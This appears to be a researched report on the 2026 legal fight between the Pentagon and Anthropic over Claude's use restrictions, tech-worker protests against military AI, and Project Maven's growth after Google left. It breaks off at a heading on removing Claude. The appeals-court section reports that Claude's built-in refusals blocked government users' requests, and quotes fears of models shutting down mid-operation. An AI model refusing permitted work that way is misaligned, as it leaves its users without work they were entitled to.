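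Exclusion does apply to those products. It usually takes the form of debarment, which bars a company from federal contracts for reasons such as fraud or a serious breach of contract. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond. A supply chain risk designation can bypass that procedure, and Rosen called its use against an American company unprecedented.

The government's most drastic option is to compel supply under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to use the act to get Claude without the two restrictions but never did, so no court has decided whether the law allows this. Anthropic could have complied without changing the model, because the restrictions were only written terms. If a company had trained its model to refuse to choose targets, the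 government would have had to order it to retrain the model, which would be harder to describe as an order for an existing product.

Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic or to compel it to cooperate. Lin saw the two threats as inconsistent, since compulsion treated the company as essential to national security and exclusion treated it as a danger. They are not strictly contradictory, because the Pentagon could have considered Claude indispensable and Anthropic unreliable. But an official who feared that Anthropic would poison its model would be unlikely to force the company to supply it.

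In the end the government excluded Anthropic while demanding its help. In a post on 27 February, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March relied on two laws.

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary can do this only if there is a risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" the system. He must also find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available,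 and tell Congress which ones he considered.

The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, section 4713 of Title 41. Its definition of a supply chain risk is similar, but it uses "otherwise manipulate" in place of the 2010 law's "otherwise subvert", a difference that became important in court.

Anthropic had to bring two cases, both filed on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the DC Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. A company must file such a challenge within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law before Lin in San Francisco, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

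The early rulings also differed. On 26 March, Lin blocked all the measures before her. On 8 April, the DC Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. From then on, one designation was blocked while another that Hegseth had made the same day remained in force.

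### Lin's ruling of 27 August

The US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. Anthropic won most of its claims but lost some of those against individual agencies, as well as its claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She asked whether the company's public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". In his memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one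 reason the risk had grown.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this, because the Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for two years without calling them a risk. The Pentagon's lawyers also said the department feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the lawful-use clause would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

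Lin's finding on motive is debatable. Amodei refused the clause and criticised it in the same public statement, so the government could have been reacting to either when it acted a day later. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days before the statement, as the penalty for refusing. Lin answered that he made the threat only after the press had reported on the talks. The breadth of the measures is better evidence for her conclusion, because a dispute over weapons and surveillance does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

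Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without first telling the company its reasons and letting it respond. The government said Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Lin replied that this is enough only in a real emergency, which the government had not shown. An earlier hearing might have made a difference, since Anthropic could have corrected the memo's mistaken claim that the company could disable a deployed model.

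On the 2010 law itself, Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" as referring to covert attacks. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not fit that description. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps:

- Its letters to congressional committees did not discuss any less intrusive measure.
- Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
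- He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

In his most sweeping order, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed the order, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it.

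The order hurt Anthropic's business before Lin blocked it. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but the injunction was protecting the company by then.

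Lin struck down both the designation under the 2010 law and Hegseth's order to contractors, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

### The DC Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the DC Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

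The majority's reading of "manipulate" decided much of the case. Anthropic argued that the law targets hostile states and other bad actors, so it applies only if a supplier means harm. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority rejected this argument. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

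The majority then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

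This is a good argument about trained refusals. An officer does not care whether a model stops out of malice or caution, and testing cannot cover every request. At the May hearing, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Government lawyers similarly told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

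The argument is much weaker for the two restrictions in dispute, which were only contract terms. The refusals that Lin's opinion describes were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. Other companies' models also refuse requests and behave unpredictably. But the majority did not think judges should weigh the risks. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them.

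On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. This only partly answers Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position on military AI and for how the company did so.

The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The Pentagon had excluded the company immediately, saying the matter was urgent. Michael was still sending Amodei contract drafts on the day the notice arrived, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

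Henderson dissented over the definition, writing that Congress had passed the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" who deceive the government. She argued that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article".

Both readings have some support in the text. Henderson's fits the way judges often read a general word in light of the words around it, since "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage". But Congress put "maliciously" before only one item, where it would have been unnecessary if every item required malice, which favours Katsas. Henderson's reading seems better overall, because under the majority's reading, a supplier could become a security risk by openly doing what its contract entitles it to do.

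### Which exclusions are in force

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different orders. Lin had no authority over the exclusion under the 2018 law, and the DC Circuit reviewed only that exclusion. Their readings of the statutes are compatible, since a company might "manipulate" a product without being an "adversary" that tries to "subvert" it. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and for much the same reasons. But neither court has to follow the other, so the conflict can last until a higher court resolves it.

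| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | Federal agencies | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity with Anthropic | Every military contractor, in all its business | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon and contractors, for national security systems | Struck down by Lin |
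| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and contractors, for the Pentagon's information systems | In force |
| The Pentagon's ordinary choice of suppliers | Companies that want to sell to it | Unaffected by either ruling |

It is unclear how far the remaining exclusion reaches for contractors. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said during the California case that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude in its other business, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon. The lawyers also said that the Pentagon could separately tell contractors not to use Claude in this way. Their assurances concerned the 2010 law, so a cautious contractor might not rely on them under the 2018 law.

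Anthropic asked the DC Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice Congress required. Appeals courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch. The request was still undecided on 20 November.

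The California case may not be over either. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the DC Circuit ruled. ABC News reported that the government was expected to fight the August judgment too.

### What this means for the next contract

Lin's ruling would help a company if the government punished it for what it had said or attacked its unrelated business. The ruling does little to protect a use restriction, because the Pentagon can still refuse to sign a contract that includes one. The Pentagon can also exclude a company under the 2018 law instead of the 2010 law, and any challenge must then go to the DC Circuit, wherever the company is based. Katsas's reading will apply to every such case unless that court or the Supreme Court changes the result.

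That reading makes a firm restriction riskier than a vague one, so suppliers have a legal reason to choose the weaker promise. For example, a supplier might insist on a clause forbidding the military to attack any target that an operator has not individually approved. If the Pentagon found the clause unreasonable, officials could call the supplier a supply chain risk, even if it had negotiated openly. The "should not" in Google's reported contract would be much safer, because it leaves Google nothing to enforce.

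Technical safeguards may be even riskier, because a classifier that blocks a lawful targeting request literally "declines to grant or allow" something. OpenAI says the agreement it signed with the Pentagon gives it full discretion over its safeguards, so the company is in no immediate danger. But the Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's two restrictions before deciding they were intolerable.

A company can reduce the danger somewhat by settling its restrictions before the military comes to depend on the product, telling the Pentagon which requests the model will refuse, and agreeing on exceptions for emergencies in advance. Officials would then find it harder to describe a refusal as a surprise. These steps would not guarantee much, though, since Anthropic says it had agreed to missile defence, and the Pentagon excluded it anyway.

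The government's supporters think suppliers should have less bargaining power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital AI supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the DC Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

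Before 2026, a company that could not agree on terms with the Pentagon could expect to lose the Pentagon's own orders. It now also risks losing sales to every contractor that builds military systems, and those contractors have a reason to avoid a supplier that might be excluded next. Anthropic warned in its request for rehearing that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade associations representing government contractors had told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

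A company can keep some leverage if the government badly wants its product. In April, about six weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

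## Staff letters, resignations and dismissals after Maven

The government can punish a company for refusing military work, but the company's own staff may press it to refuse. Google's employees helped push the company out of Project Maven in 2018. Staff at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have protested against military work several times since. None of the later protests described here made a company give up a US military contract, though some may have helped win smaller concessions.

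### How staff can put pressure on a company

A staff letter has no legal force, so managers respond mainly to what might follow it, most obviously resignations. Replacing an engineer takes months, and some engineers are much harder to replace than others. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes his campaign against the company's Pentagon deal. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if about ten of its stars were ready to leave.

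Even if no one resigns, protest can also damage recruitment, because graduates with several offers may choose another company. Publicity can put off customers too, and staff can easily attract it because they have documents that journalists want. The Intercept published Google's internal emails about Maven the day before Google said it would not renew the contract.

Employees can also stay and refuse the work. This is most effective when a project needs their particular skills, as Maven needed Google's engineers to build custom software. Refusing is harder with a general-purpose model like Gemini, because an engineer who improves it for other customers also improves it for the Pentagon.

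Finally, staff can form a union. If the employer recognises it, managers have to negotiate instead of just reading a petition, and the union can threaten to strike. But the law may limit what the employer has to negotiate about.

### Headsets and cloud services, 2019 to 2025

Only one of the main protests between 2019 and 2025 was about combat equipment. The others were about cloud services for Israel, which can support military operations but are not weapons.

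| Protest | Subject | Demand | Signatures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | Weapons: a US Army combat headset | Cancel the contract, stop all weapons work and appoint an outside ethics board | More than 50 when the letter became public | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Google and Amazon, 2021 to 2024 | Cloud services: Project Nimbus | Leave Nimbus and cut ties with the Israeli military | More than 90 at Google and 300 at Amazon in 2021 | Both kept the contract; Google fired about 50 people in 2024 |
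| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Cloud services | Investigate military use of Google's cloud and cut off military users | Nearly 200 | No known change |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Cloud services: Azure | End work for the Israeli military | More than 1,000, by the organisers' count | Microsoft fired at least six people, then cut off some services to one Israeli unit |

The Microsoft headset was a version of its HoloLens, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The Army had awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract and wanted the device to increase soldiers' "lethality". In their letter, staff wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons". A soldier wearing the headset would still aim and fire, so the protest was not about autonomous weapons. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in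 democracies". Microsoft later won a production deal worth up to $22 billion. It handed the programme to Anduril in 2025 after years of technical trouble, not because of the letter.

Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, in 2021. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract does not let either company shut down its services or deny them to particular parts of the government. Google therefore could not have cut off the Israeli military, as staff wanted, without breaking the contract. Google has said that the contract is not meant for "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence, but The Intercept describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers.

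In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California, including one in the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

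The DeepMind letter followed in May, and about 5% of the lab's staff signed it. Time magazine reported that managers responded by pointing to Google's rules for cloud customers, and that this did not satisfy the organisers.

Protesters interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary event in April 2025 and a speech by Nadella in May. In August some of them occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired employees after each protest. In September it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israel was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and credited the newspaper's reporting.

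Staff had kept the subject in the news for months, which may have made Microsoft act sooner. But the company also had evidence from The Guardian that a customer was breaking its rules, which a petition alone does not provide.

### The joint letter of February 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, staff at competing companies took Anthropic's side. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". This request was much narrower than that of the Maven letter, which had asked Google to stay out of warfare altogether.

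The signatories hoped to keep the Pentagon from playing the companies against each other. If Google and OpenAI refused the same uses as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have no obvious alternative supplier, and each company would risk less by refusing. If either accepted, the Pentagon could more easily replace the others.

An open letter by Google and OpenAI employees in solidarity with Anthropic had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) put the number at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly 1,000. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*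 describes a wider set of letters, joined by Amazon and Microsoft workers, that called on companies to limit or reject Pentagon contracts.

OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, while people were still signing the letter. The deal's weapons clause added almost nothing to the rules the Pentagon already had to follow.

After staff objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, as quoted by Beatrice Nolan, and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March the company made one concession by adding its language on surveillance of Americans, but it announced nothing similar on weapons. Staff can claim some of the credit for the new language, but their influence can't be separated from that of the customers.

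Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's hardware and robotics staff, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026)). She called her decision a matter of "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), and expressed "deep respect" for Altman. She was therefore objecting to how quickly OpenAI had agreed to these terms, not to military work as such.

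The Decoder (2026) corrected its report to say that Kalinowski was not a researcher and that other people led the robotics and consumer hardware divisions, although several headlines had called her the head of robotics. Her departure gave the protest publicity, but she was not the kind of leading model builder whose loss Turner thought would change a company's mind.

Two days after she resigned, employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The signers included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project.

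### Google staff and the classified contract

Turner had been trying to recruit Dean for weeks. In January he had started campaigning against Google's cloud sales to US immigration agencies, and he shifted his focus to the Pentagon when he read that Google was close to a deal with it. On 26 February he posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He asked them privately to sign a petition, because he understood that Google discouraged open organising in large internal channels.

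The petition asked Dean to fight for the same limits that Anthropic had. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported more than 100 signatures, and Turner puts the final number at about 250. Turner reasoned that Dean would have to leave if Google accepted a lawful-use clause, because Dean had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Its contract language would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed each one by up to ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it but would have had to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. This would have helped staff notice if managers quietly weakened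 a limit, as Google had done with its principles in 2025.

Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation. Turner writes that senior managers assured him through March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

On 27 April more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai in a letter to reject classified military work entirely, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". The demand reasonably went further than February's, since on a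 classified network staff would have no way to learn whether the military was respecting a narrower limit.

News that Google had signed came out that same night, and Turner heard it at 11:45 p.m. through a group on the messaging app Signal. In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military and planned to continue. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. The researcher said many colleagues still did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

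Turner resigned. In June a Google director also resigned, calling the decision "unavoidable" and saying that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, left over Google's contracts with the US and Israel. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she had stopped working the day after the classified deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She said that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

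Dean left in August, and Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Several other prominent researchers left at the same time, and Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, points to different problems at the lab.

The protests had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven, and that the court brief had made them more worried that it might "bow out again". Their concern may have slowed the deal. It also gave the Pentagon a reason to want terms that left Google little control, such as the contract's denial of any right to veto.

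### The union campaign at DeepMind

In May 2026, some DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, for collective bargaining. Computer Weekly reports that 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind voted for the request, but Google told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. John Chadfield of the CWU said managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset". On 12 November the unions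 asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)).

According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account published on 1 December, organisers expected a ballot soon. The ballot would cover about 1,200 people, compared with about 1,000 in earlier reports. The organisers also want employees to be able to refuse projects for ethical reasons, especially technology that lets militaries automate killing.

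Even if the unions win the ballot, they may not get this. Management argues that it would only have to negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this position, because an employer that has to recognise a union only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to discuss more. The unions' bargaining power would then depend on how much the company needs their members. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. Liguori thinks that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance, but she says that a strike is not close.

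The campaign has a better chance of protecting people who speak out. When she resigned, Liguori published a DeepMind employment contract that barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Google is now looking to change such clauses, including for people who have already signed them. Separately, British law now gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

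### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

A smaller share of staff joined the 2026 protest than the Maven one. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter when Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees, or about one in 20. In 2026, 1,000 signed from a workforce of about 190,000, or roughly one in 200. The 2026 signatories included senior people and many AI researchers, so their share of the workforce understates their importance, but managers could reasonably conclude that most of the company would not revolt.

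| Factor | 2018 | 2026 | How well it explains the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of contract | $9 million to $15 million, with hopes of much more | Value of the classified deal unknown; ceiling of $200 million on the 2025 award | Partly |
| Job market | Good for most engineers | Layoffs for many, but fierce competition for top researchers | Partly |
| Secrecy | Staff could discuss the project on internal lists | Classified use, and fewer places to organise | Partly |
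| Management's attitude | Held debates and promised principles | Defended the work and had fired earlier protesters | Well |
| Rival suppliers | Microsoft and Amazon were willing | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms | Poorly by itself |
| Penalty for refusing | Lost business | Possible exclusion from defence work | Plausibly, but without direct evidence |

Google had more military business to protect in 2026 than in 2018. The Next Web reports that Google had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and that Gemini was available to 3 million Pentagon personnel. But Google had also expected Maven to lead to much larger contracts, and it withdrew from a $10 billion competition in 2018. The bigger difference may be in what staff were asking for. Google could let the Maven contract run out, but in 2026 it would have had to turn down classified work involving its most important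 product while the Pentagon was pressing every supplier to accept.

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, blames the weaker job market. She told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have reduced workers' influence and made it harder to organise. This explanation fits ordinary engineers better than the researchers who build Gemini. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)). Researchers like them could have put real pressure on Google, but none is publicly known to have threatened to leave over the Pentagon deal, so Turner's theory that a few stars could have stopped the deal remains untested.

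Google staff learned of Maven about five months after the company had won the work, but in 2026 they knew about the classified negotiations beforehand from the press. Organising was harder in 2026, though. Laura Nolan says Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Staff also had less evidence to show colleagues, because they could not see how the military would use the model.

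The best-supported explanation is that Google's management had changed its mind about military work. Its leaders treated the 2018 backlash as a reason to leave Maven, but by 2026 they were willing to do military work despite a backlash. Google had already fired the Nimbus protesters in 2024 and dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 before the Pentagon demanded a lawful-use clause from any company.

Competition explains less of the change, since employees who signed the Maven letter were already responding to the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work. The new factor in 2026 was that the Pentagon punished a company for refusing. It moved to exclude Anthropic, and Google signed two months later. Turner had warned managers that Google's government contracts and antitrust cases would make it likely to give in, and that prediction was correct. But nobody outside Google's leadership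 knows whether the company signed because it feared the government or would have signed anyway.

### Whether staff should have a say

Many people in the industry want to do military work, and some Google employees defended Maven in 2018. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. There is no reliable survey of how many of their colleagues agree. The large majority of Google employees signed nothing, but some of them had never heard of the letter, so not signing can't be counted as support.

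The main argument against staff influence is that voters elect the government but not the engineers. The Pentagon made the same argument against Amodei. Most of the engineers lack the clearances to know why the military wants a system, and many at DeepMind in London are not American citizens. If a few hundred of them can end a contract, they also decide for colleagues who would gladly have done the work. Hassabis made a related argument to DeepMind's staff, saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

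Turner replies that Google could have supplied the Pentagon while refusing particular uses, so supporting democracies did not require it to accept every demand. This is a fair answer to Hassabis, but it does not settle who should decide which uses to refuse. Staff know things that officials need to know, especially about how models fail. Managers and the Pentagon therefore have a reason to listen to them, but not to give them the final decision.

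The democratic objection is much weaker against employees who only refuse to do the work themselves, because the government can still find someone else and a free country does not normally force civilians to build weapons. Microsoft recognised this in 2018 when it said that staff who objected to military projects could ask to move to other work. A similar right at DeepMind would help someone assigned to a drone project, but it would have done little for Liguori, who was already working on electricity grids and still came to see her job as "building the nice face of the devil".

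## What happens when a supplier leaves

Employees who want their company to refuse military work usually hear that another company will do it instead. Enough time has now passed to test this claim against two refusals. Google stopped working on Project Maven in March 2019, and the Pentagon spent about seven months of 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Google chose to leave, while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude under two restrictions and the Pentagon excluded it. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, Reuters reported.

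### Maven after Google

No single company replaced Google. ECS Federal, which had held the main contract while Google worked under it, remained Maven's primary support contractor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. Between September 2018 and February 2020, the project issued three contracts to ECS and one to a company called MORSE, and made a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report cited in Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion*.

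After Google's contract ended, another company maintained the Google algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended the work, as Kraus recounts. Wingfield and Gold broke the news in *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*, and GeekWire identified the start-up as Xnor.ai, for which Apple had paid about $200 million. Apple declined to discuss the acquisition. Maven had now lost a second supplier within about a year, this time without a staff letter or a set of principles, and the project kept growing.

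Colonel Cukor, who ran Maven, had wanted a clickable map from Google, but Google never built one. In 2018 he started working with Palantir, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and a few others on a platform that would show drone video, other data and Maven's detections on one screen. Palantir's prototype gradually won out and became the Maven Smart System. Cukor had helped bring Palantir's software to Afghanistan in 2011, so he might well have chosen the company even if Google had stayed. The company had begun on a different part of the job while Google was still under contract, although The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) described Palantir as filling the void that Google had left.

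Maven was very important to Palantir, whose Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down. A member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

The finished system finds possible targets in drone or satellite images and puts a yellow box around each one. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that this used to take eight or nine separate systems. People still choose the targets and order the strikes, so Maven remains a decision-support system.

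The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 people. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would explain why other commands wanted the software.

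In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion, because officials expected far more demand over the next four years, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Google's share had been worth $15 million at most. The Pentagon may not spend up to the ceiling, but use of the system was also growing quickly, with more than 20,000 users that May. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Palantir sells the system, and nobody has published a count to check its claim against.

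Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make it a program of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Officials had until the end of September to finish the change. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called that schedule ambitious. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

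In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The number measures speed but does not show how carefully anyone checked each target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it offers no evidence on errors or civilian deaths to support this.

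### The removal of Claude

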